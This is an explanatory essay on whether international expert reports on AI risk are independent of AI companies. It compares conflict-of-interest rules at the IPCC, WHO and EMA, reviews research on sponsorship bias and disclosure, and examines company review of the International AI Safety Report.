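# The independence of expert reports on AI risk from AI companies

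## What independence from AI developers means and how older scientific panels protect it

Governments have begun to commission expert assessments of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could become. In an expert assessment, appointed experts judge the evidence on a question for governments or the public. The United Kingdom launched the best-known one, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. The United Nations has since appointed a scientific panel of forty members. Readers give such reports weight because they expect the authors to have no stake in the answer. Yet the authors depend on frontier developers for much of their information. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and have a stake in what the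 reports conclude.

An assessment is independent of AI developers to the extent that they cannot decide or covertly influence what the experts conclude. Experts can still talk to companies under this definition. Climate science and medicine faced the problem of protecting experts' independence earlier, and the bodies that assess evidence in those fields have written detailed rules for it.

### What developers know and what they stand to lose

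AI companies hold much of the evidence on AI risk, including their unreleased models, the tests they ran on them and their records of what went wrong in use. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published after an expert workshop in July 2024, lists proprietary data that an assessment could use: results of model evaluations, data on capabilities, deployment statistics and observed impacts. No one collects or publishes such information systematically, and the companies guard much of it for commercial reasons.

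The same companies gain or lose depending on what the experts find. A warning can bring regulation or put off customers. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe how, in June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. They cite it as the kind of discretionary intervention that an expert report can push governments towards.

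Letting developers take part in an assessment can make it more current and accurate. Pouget and colleagues point out that an assessment limited to peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, because researchers at the frontier often publish outside journals and companies own the newest data. Many of the people who best understand the latest systems also work for the companies that built them. Companies can catch factual errors too. If a report's writers misunderstand how a developer ran a test, the error will be published unless someone who knows the test reads the draft.

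A company chooses what it hands over. Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could all influence that choice. An author who receives three reassuring test reports cannot tell whether there was a fourth. Comments on a draft are a subtler risk, because a reviewer can change the report without disputing any fact, for example by asking for "may" instead of "does" in twenty places. Self-censorship is even harder to detect because it leaves no record. A researcher who needs early access to a company's next model, or hopes for a job there, may drop a criticism before anyone objects to it. Pressure inside companies can be more direct. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that some large US technology firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. These are all accusations and plausible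 mechanisms. Studies of sponsored research have tried to establish whether such pressures change published conclusions.

### Interest, conflict and bias

A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not it does. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation (IPCC, 2024). The guidelines of the World Health Organization (WHO) also cover interests that people could reasonably perceive as having such an effect. Appearances matter because allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report, however competent its panel. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies,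 makes this point about its own studies in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*.

An author has a conflict of interest because of the position they are in. The IPCC says its requirements do not assess anyone's character or ability to act objectively despite a conflict. The rules address positions rather than states of mind because proving actual bias would require comparing the text with the one a disinterested author would have written, and nobody has that text.

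The IPCC distinguishes bias from conflict of interest. It uses "bias" for a firmly held point of view, and deals with it by putting people who disagree on the same author team. A conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. In a background paper for its May 2011 session, the IPCC traced this distinction to the US National Research Council. Outside reviewers had recommended the Council's policy as a model. A professor who has argued for years that AI will end in catastrophe, or that talk of catastrophe is nonsense, has a bias, and one who also owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest as well.

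Non-financial interests make independence harder to define. IPCC authors must declare editorial posts, seats on company advisory committees and board memberships of advocacy groups where these are significant and relevant. WHO expects its experts to hold views, but it goes a little further than the IPCC when an expert helps lead an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the question under review. It may treat that position as an interest to manage, because the expert could be expected to defend it. For AI, that reasoning would apply to the head of a campaign against frontier development as well as to an executive at a frontier developer.

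### Where influence can enter, and what can stop it

A company can affect an assessment at five points.

- Whoever pays can shape the scope, the staffing and the chances of a next edition.
- The people who write the text choose what to include and how strongly to word it.
- Suppliers of evidence determine what the authors get to see in the first place.
- Those who review drafts can correct errors and can also press for omissions. Where the reader is a company with a chance to comment, correct or ask for removals before a report appears, the usual term is pre-publication review.
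- Whoever approves publication has editorial control, the power to decide what the published text says.

A report may be independent of AI developers on four of these points but not on the fifth. For example, a report with no company funding or company authors can still rely almost entirely on test results that developers selected.

The most common safeguard is disclosure through a declaration of interests. This is a person's written list of jobs, payments, shares, grants and other ties relevant to the work. Disclosure helps readers allow for possible bias, but it doesn't change the text. WHO tells its staff that public disclosure mitigates a conflict of interest but "does not eliminate" it. Recusal goes further, because the person steps aside from any decision or passage in which they have an interest. Exclusion keeps the person out altogether, so the panel loses their expertise.

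Balanced author teams guard against one-sided opinion much better than against financial interests, which members with opposing views can share. Employees of two rival developers, for example, may disagree about each other's models but both have an interest in light regulation. Published review comments let outsiders see who asked for which change and how the authors replied, but they cover only written requests. Neither measure makes up for evidence that a company never supplied.

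### The IPCC: private declarations, public comments

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, following recommendations from the InterAcademy Council, which had reviewed its procedures. The IPCC says its funding comes from two UN agencies (the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme), member governments and the UN climate convention. It lists no companies among its funders.

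Every IPCC lead author files a declaration of interests before starting work and reports changes each year. The form covers employment, consultancies, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony and who pays for the author's IPCC travel. Authors declare only current interests. These include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying some day, which is considered too speculative. A researcher who softens criticism of a company in the hope of working there later would therefore not have to declare that hope.

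Tucker and colleagues' summary of the arrangement, confidential disclosure reviewed by a standing committee, is accurate for the IPCC's leadership. For authors, the bureau of the relevant Working Group (the officers who run that part of the assessment) does the first check. The Conflict of Interest Committee takes the cases that bureaux refer to it and reviews their decisions when an author asks. It consists of the IPCC's own elected executives and two legal experts from the parent agencies, so the panel largely oversees itself, although members must step aside when their own case comes up.

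An author can resolve a conflict by selling the asset or by recusal, and one who cannot resolve it has to leave. The committee may still keep an author whose contribution is unique if it judges the conflict manageable, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons. Everything else on the forms stays confidential, so outsiders cannot check what other authors declared. The secretariat destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends.

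The policy does not cover contributing authors, who supply material for a chapter, or expert reviewers, who comment on drafts. An oil company's scientist can therefore review a chapter without filing a form. The IPCC relies on publicity instead, and posts the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses on its website once the report is final (IPCC, 2013). Comments are not anonymous, according to an IPCC note to reviewers, and the published report lists reviewers with their affiliations (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). Each chapter also has two to four Review Editors, who take no part in the drafting and check that the authors give every substantive comment proper consideration.

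IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may also cite company reports after checking their quality and validity. If a source is not publicly available, they must deposit a copy, and reviewers can ask to see it. They may not cite personal communications of scientific results. Applied to AI, these rules would let authors cite a developer's published safety report, but not a test result that the developer showed them in confidence and would not let reviewers see. This would protect readers' ability to check the evidence but exclude some of the newest results.

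Government representatives approve each IPCC Summary for Policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the long chapters beneath it, which doesn't require agreement on each line and leaves the lead authors responsible for the content. After acceptance, the authors may still have to change a chapter to make it consistent with the summary, so wording that governments negotiated can enter the chapters, though the IPCC requires a written record of such changes.

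The IPCC's approval procedure gives governments, but not companies, a say in the final decision. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC process of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise, but they also credit the procedure with winning the political support that carries findings into national policy. At the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, by contrast, governments supply data and review drafts but approve nothing. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this lighter model would suit AI, where security and economic interests are stronger than in radiation science, which is fairly settled. The IPCC's one modest rule for keeping writing and approval separate is that authors should avoid being in a position to approve, on a government's behalf, text they helped write.

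### WHO: graded exclusion

In October 2014, WHO's *Declaration of Interest Policy for Experts* (2014) informed staff of a revised policy for outside experts. The accompanying guidelines treat any interest from the four years before the work as current, and they include the interests of spouses and children. Unlike the IPCC's rules, they also cover peer reviewers.

WHO officials assess each declaration before they issue an invitation. They weigh the size and nature of the interest against the measures available to protect the decision, and consider whether somebody else has the same expertise. An expert with a minor interest takes part, and WHO discloses the interest at the start of the meeting and in the report. An expert with a more serious interest either sits out the relevant part of the meeting or gives a view and leaves the decision to others. An expert whose interest is too significant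 for either arrangement does not attend. Officials choose between these outcomes by considering how the interest would look to a "reasonable person on the street". Disclosure alone is not enough if a well-informed person might conclude that the interest had tainted the proceedings.

The chair of a WHO expert group must have no real or perceived conflict of interest, and officials should aim for a majority of experts who have declared none. WHO publishes the names and short biographies of proposed members and gives the public at least two weeks to report interests the members may have left out. WHO keeps the disclosure forms confidential, as the IPCC does, but publishes the interests that led it to set conditions on someone's participation.

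Company representatives can attend WHO meetings without filing a declaration. WHO invites them to present their employer's views, and they take no part in the assessment or the advice. The arrangement depends on everyone knowing in what capacity each person is speaking. A developer's engineer could explain a test to an AI panel in the same way, as long as the panel did not count the engineer as one of its independent experts.

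### The European Medicines Agency: public declarations and expert witnesses

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has the strictest rules of the three bodies. Its *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since 1 May 2025, bars people from the agency's work if they currently work for a pharmaceutical company, advise one on general matters, or own shares in one. Diversified funds that somebody else manages do not count. Former employees and consultants face restrictions for three years after that work ends, including a ban on chairing scientific committees. The restriction on shareholders ends once they sell their shares.

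The agency also requires committee members to tell it at once if they intend to take a job with a company, whether or not there is a contract. From that day they take no further part in the agency's activities. This partly addresses the problem of future employment, which the IPCC's rule leaves open, though it depends on members reporting their own intentions.

EMA publishes every expert's declaration and curriculum vitae on its website, and it records the restrictions it applied in the minutes of its scientific committees. It checks declarations before and after the work, and has a separate procedure for false or incomplete ones. According to EMA's *Handling competing interests*, the agency also reports on its independence rules every year, and last revised them to align with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel, which has published no declarations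 by individual members, to move closer to EMA's approach. They would add a standing committee and recusal rules because they think disclosure alone is not enough.

EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, has warned that a strict reading of the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) conflict-of-interest rules could worsen shortages of experts as research grows more specialised, according to Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFPIA represents the companies whose influence the rules are meant to limit, but EMA itself accepts that experts often have competing interests. When only a few people have the necessary knowledge and all of them have disqualifying ties, EMA may invite one as an "expert witness" to give written or oral testimony. The witness attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is also present, and takes no part in the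 deliberations or conclusions.

That solution only partly works for AI. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the European Union has to submit its trial data to the regulator, so the agency can exclude industry employees from its deliberations and still see the evidence. Scientists writing an international report on AI risk have no such power, and a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to share any data. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, perhaps the government institutes that test AI models, which would receive confidential data from developers and filter, aggregate and anonymise it before passing it to scientists. Reporting duties, and legal protection for companies that report, could encourage accurate disclosure. The intermediary would decide what the scientists see, and would need its own rules against pressure from the companies that supply the data.

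## Whether company ties change what research concludes

Researchers have found that medical studies favour a product more often when its manufacturer sponsors them. In AI, researchers have counted how many scientists have ties to technology companies and looked at which topics company scientists study. The AI studies described below do not compare what scientists with and without ties conclude about the same risk. The belief that company ties bias expert reports on AI therefore rests largely on analogy with tobacco, medicine and, more recently, social media.

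### Tobacco and drug trials

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published one of the best-known results in 1998. They collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of passive smoking and checked which authors had links to the tobacco industry. The odds that a review would call passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high if its authors had such links. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news report on the study, reported this as "88 times more likely", which is a larger claim.

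Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reviews by unaffiliated authors conclude that passive smoking is harmless. The odds are then 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 88 gives odds of nearly 10 to 1, so about 91 of every 100 reviews by affiliated authors would reach the same conclusion. In this example, affiliated authors are about nine times as likely as unaffiliated authors to reach it.

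Review articles are more like expert assessments than single experiments are, because writing a review or an assessment means reading existing studies and judging what they add up to. Very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so most authors had wide freedom to choose which studies to discuss. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them. Even so, the odds ratio of 88 does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger.

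The evidence on medicines is broader, and the effect is smaller. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the sponsor's product 1.34 times as often as the other studies. At that rate, if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would, with a margin of error from roughly 60 to 75. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to report results showing that the treatment worked.

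This review rates its evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results and low for conclusions. On harms, the reviewers could combine only four papers, and the margin of error was too wide to tell whether sponsorship made any difference. Bero, the review's senior author, described it more strongly, as "definitive evidence" of bias, in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

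Ordinary checks of study quality did not reveal the problem. Sponsored and independent studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and reported outcomes equally well. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, according to the six papers that examined this. Part of the overall difference may arise innocently, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless the drug already looks promising. That would not explain conclusions that go beyond the results. A panel that reads an AI developer's safety tests therefore has to check who chose the question and whether the summary matches the data, as well as whether the methods were sound.

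### Ties in research on social media and AI

Scientists who study social media depend on companies for data, much as AI researchers do. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a preprint, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years. They found company ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20%. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) takes its headline from the difference. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

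The definition of a tie is broad. A scientist who recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied even if the new article is about Facebook. The researchers justify this by arguing that findings about social media can affect all the firms. However, their count is probably too low. When they compared public records with journal editors' CVs, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

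A small group of scientists holds most of the ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. These scientists publish often in leading journals, and some help decide what others can publish. Academic editors with company ties handled about a third of the articles whose academic editor the researchers could identify, and none of those articles disclosed the editor's tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of all the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This is their least certain figure, because it assumes that the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named resemble the many who stayed anonymous. The researchers have some company links themselves. Two of them, for example, belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.

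The study found that articles on how people share misinformation had more company ties than average, while articles on the dynamics of the platforms had few. Companies have an interest in research that attributes the problem to users' behaviour rather than to the design of the product. But the researchers did not compare the findings of articles with and without company ties on the same topic, and they suggest doing so in future work.

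AI safety research from companies and universities also differs in topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from six US universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Company researchers increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. They paid less attention over time to problems that appear once people use a system, such as bias.

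Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice, but universities neglected these subjects almost as much, at 6%. Commercial incentives may explain the companies' choices, while universities may lack the data to study them, as Strauss and colleagues point out. The comparison also sorts papers by the authors' employers, so a professor with a large company grant counts as academic, which could hide some of the companies' influence.

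Estimates of how much AI research companies pay for depend on what is counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identifies funders from the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. These figures are lower bounds, since authors do not always acknowledge their funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, instead counts every paper with at least one author from industry. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the company-funded papers at the ten conferences were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

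The figures that critics of company influence have used longest come from Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had. The paper presents this as a sign of how much influence companies could have over AI ethics. But its tables also show that 48 of the 83 professors working on AI in general (also 58%) had received such money, which suggests that companies funded AI researchers heavily without singling out those who worked on ethics.

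The Abdallas could not establish the funding of another 118 professors, and they chose four elite universities that may attract unusual amounts of company money. They also found that 10 of 17 commentary articles on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with past or present financial ties. Gnewuch and Ruas appear to cite the same figure as 59% of papers in "top AI journals", which makes a count of 17 articles sound like a survey of the field. The Abdallas' comparison with the tobacco industry is deliberately provocative, but they say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics, and they did not measure what the professors concluded.

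*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen authors of a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* by Bommasani and colleagues, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. *Pitfalls* treats this as a warning sign because the article called for more evidence before governments adopt far-reaching regulation. Policymakers would have wanted to know about the affiliations, but the other twelve authors signed the same text, so the undisclosed ties do not by themselves explain its position.

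### What could produce biased results

If company-funded papers on AI risk turned out to be more reassuring than independent ones, the cause might be bias in how the studies were done, the choice of questions, selective publication, or a habit of funding researchers who already agree with the company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how each of these can happen without fraud. The cause matters because a remedy for one may not address the others.

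Most people who worry about company money are thinking of biased conduct, in which a researcher designs a study, analyses the data or words the conclusion in a way that suits the company, perhaps without noticing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, company researchers counted results with a p-value below 0.1 as statistically significant. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.) Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes. One of these found that leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, although it would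 have passed the test used in the well-being study.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, and different researchers may have had honest reasons for different standards. Two examples picked by critics can't show whether company ties change conclusions. A better test would be to give the same data to several teams, some with company ties and some without, and compare their answers. Researchers can also commit publicly to a method before collecting data. That helps less when a company has tried several designs in private and knows which one gives the answer it wants.

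The choice of questions can mislead readers even if every published answer is correct. Coca-Cola drew attention away from sugar by funding research on the link between inactivity and obesity, which is real. Researchers can detect this by comparing the topics that companies and independent funders support, as the studies of social media and AI safety did. They can then check whether papers with company ties still look more favourable than independent papers on the same question. If the difference disappears, the choice of questions explains it.

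Selective publication occurs when a company runs many studies and releases only the ones it likes. Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company on a measure that failed, although it must have tried some. Outsiders could measure this bias if companies had to list each study in a public register before starting it, because anyone could then look for missing results. Without a register, outsiders have to wait for leaks or lawsuits to reveal unpublished studies.

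Companies may also fund people who already agree with them. Researchers with convenient views then get more money, publish more and rise to senior posts, even if none of them changes their conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla recount how the tobacco industry's lawyers looked for sympathetic academics, as litigation documents show. One way to distinguish this kind of selection from funding that changes researchers' conclusions is to follow the same scientists over time. If their work was just as favourable before their first company grant, the company probably chose them for their views. Awarding grants by lottery among qualified applicants would give more convincing evidence, because the winners and losers would have had similar views at the start. Economists ran a comparable field experiment in Gujarat, India, where they randomised how auditors were paid.

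None of the AI studies above uses such a design. Even for social media, where the data are better, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or chose scientists who already had those priorities.

Research on AI coding tools might allow a first comparison of vendor-funded and independent results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of that research, flags trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that its vendor funded, and relies on independent work where it can. It does not calculate whether vendor-funded studies report larger gains. Such a comparison would have to match studies by tool, task and type of programmer to separate the funder's influence from ordinary differences between experiments.

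Recusal and exclusion guard against biased conduct by an expert panel's own members, but not against a research literature that companies have skewed by choosing which questions to fund and which results to release.

### Whether disclosure helps

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which disclosing a conflict of interest made advice worse. Disclosure is supposed to let readers discount what a conflicted expert tells them, but the paper argues that people discount biased advice too little even after a warning, and that advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate.

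Cain describes the experiment in full in his doctoral dissertation. The researchers recruited 147 students and made some of them "estimators", who guessed the value of coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The other students were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more if the guess was too high, and in half of these cases a bold note under the advice disclosed this to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

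| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimator | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

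Advisers inflated their advice more than twice as much with disclosure as without it. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their errors grew.

The evidence that disclosure made the advice worse is stronger than the evidence that it hurt the estimators. The drop in estimators' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the true value. This explains why a hidden conflict did not reduce accuracy in the table, and why the average guess under disclosure was within two cents of the jars' average value even though individual guesses were further off. When the researchers instead measured errors against unconflicted advisers' private estimates of the jars' values, hidden conflicts increased errors and disclosed conflicts increased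 them further.

A second experiment, with 261 people, addressed some of these weaknesses. Participants estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh from detailed information and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand, so nobody could miss it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict.

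In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. The first is that advisers might exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Many did, though a smaller group became more restrained because they feared they would lose all influence if they obviously exaggerated. The second is that advisers might feel that a warning gives them moral permission to mislead. The evidence for this was stronger, since participants judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

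People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

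Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a game in which an adviser gained if the other player picked the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of players followed the advice if the conflict was hidden, and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Players said they felt uncomfortable appearing to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The effect shrank when somebody other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when players could decide in private. Readers of an expert report decide in private and never meet most of its authors, so this pressure should affect them much less than it affects a patient facing a doctor.

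Other experimenters have found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how earlier advice had turned out. Church and Kuang found that it helped when people could punish bad advisers. Sah argued that disclosure works in medicine because doctors have a strong norm of putting patients first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers often knew which answers were definitely wrong, so a false recommendation exposed them. Real experts usually work with uncertain evidence, so they can believe, or claim to believe, the answer that suits them.

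This is a fair objection, though Cain is defending his own earlier findings. There is some support from outside his group in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task in a market where advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse. AI risk looks more like the uncertain cases than the ones where lies are easy to spot, because an expert who plays down a danger that might appear in five years can remain plausible for most of that time.

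The experiments differ greatly from the work of a scientific panel. Advisers in the coin-jar study earned money directly from each inflated guess, whereas a scientist with an old company grant gets nothing for a particular sentence in a report. Co-authors and reviewers can also object to an overstatement, but the student advisers had neither. The experimenters also assigned the conflicts, so advisers could not avoid disclosure by turning down the money. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure works in other areas, such as product safety, it does so mostly by changing the behaviour of those who must disclose. A scientist who knows that a consultancy will be listed publicly may turn it down, and these experiments could not detect that benefit.

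Disclosure also worked better when people could compare advice. In one of the 2011 experiments, participants who received only conflicted advice took it almost at face value, while those who also heard from an unconflicted adviser gave it less weight. This happened only when both pieces of advice arrived together, each was clearly labeled, and the conflicted advice was visibly biased. Marking company sources, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk, is therefore likely to help readers most where the report also cites independent work on the same question.

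## The International AI Safety Report: company reviewers and the final say

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report before publication, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over its wording. None of the report's writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' comments changed the report, because the published editions include neither the comments nor the writers' replies.

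### Origins and roles

As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned Bengio to lead the report. His team published an interim report for the Seoul summit in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026 for the summit in India. All three summarise existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, and none recommends policies.

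Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name 33 writers for the second edition: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most work at universities, research organisations and think tanks. Another 24 people serve as senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan.

Governments give input through a separate body, the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member. The panel's role is limited to advising the chair and giving technical feedback. A secretariat handles the administration. Nine of the secretariat's members come from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests developers' models, and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

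### From draft to publication

Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then compile a draft of the whole report, which goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", so the people who wrote a passage help judge the objections to it. The published list of roles includes no equivalent of the IPCC's Review Editors.

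A company's comments on the report can be both useful and self-interested. For example, Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can check whether this describes its tests correctly, but it also benefits if the passage emphasizes the safeguards over the worrying test results. If a company asked for the safeguards to be mentioned more prominently, the change would be accurate, helpful to readers and good for the company, and the writers would have to decide whether it also tilted the paragraph in the company's favor.

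The UK government released the first full edition on a web page titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The same paragraph thanks industry leaders for valuable input and adds that the chair and writers included feedback where needed. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control. A company that persuades the writers to change a sentence has influenced the content, even if the change was an improvement and the writers were free to refuse it.

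### The chair's authority

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: Principles and Procedures*, published on 1 February 2024, sets the rules for the first edition. It gives the chair final authority over the report's scope, choice of writers and content, including the final wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers.

Panel members have less power over the text but can object more publicly. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, and the chair and secretariat try to bring its members to agreement. If that fails, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative did this in the interim report and, as quoted by Pouget and colleagues, "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative".

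Companies have no right to record a dissent. This keeps them from using the report as a platform, but it also hides what they asked for. Readers can learn that Ireland found the interim report too gloomy and that the chair did not change the tone enough to satisfy its representative. If a developer made the same complaint about a later edition, readers would not know, whether or not the writers toned down the text.

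The principles do not mention company reviewers. They set no rules for how the secretariat chooses companies, which employees may comment, whether the comments stay confidential or whether the writers must reply to them. The interim report lists no company reviewers, so the government may not have planned for them when it wrote the principles.

The 2025 edition says its writers "collectively" had full discretion over the content, and the 2026 edition says they had it "jointly", both under the chair's leadership. This seems to conflict with the chair's final authority, but the two are compatible if discretion means that nobody outside the team could overrule it. Inside the team, the 2024 rules let Bengio overrule everyone else. The 2026 edition still gives him ultimate responsibility for the report, although it warns that the text doesn't necessarily represent his views.

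Giving one academic the final say protects the report from companies in one respect, because a developer cannot win a vote or block a consensus. But it also makes the report depend heavily on that person's judgement and ties, whereas several lead authors share responsibility for an IPCC chapter.

In January 2025, Bengio used his position as chair openly by adding a signed note to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced early test results for o3, an unreleased model. Bengio warned that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate, and that readers should interpret the report's risk assessments accordingly. He also pointed out that nobody had published information on how o3 performed in the real world. OpenAI's announcement had changed how he wanted people to read a year's work, and he could not examine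 the model himself before publication. He handled this well by putting the new material in a separate note, so readers could easily see what rested on OpenAI's results.

### The promise to disclose interests

Under paragraph 7 of the 2024 principles, reports should be transparent about their sources and their contributors' interests. The paragraph does not define "interest", and the principles do not require a declaration form, name anyone to check declarations or specify when a contributor must step aside. *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that introduced the principles, says they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. But the principles include neither the IPCC's declarations of interests nor its publication of review comments.

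None of the three publications includes individual declarations of interests. They give each person's name and usually an affiliation. The secretariat may collect declarations privately, as the IPCC does, but its published rules do not require it to.

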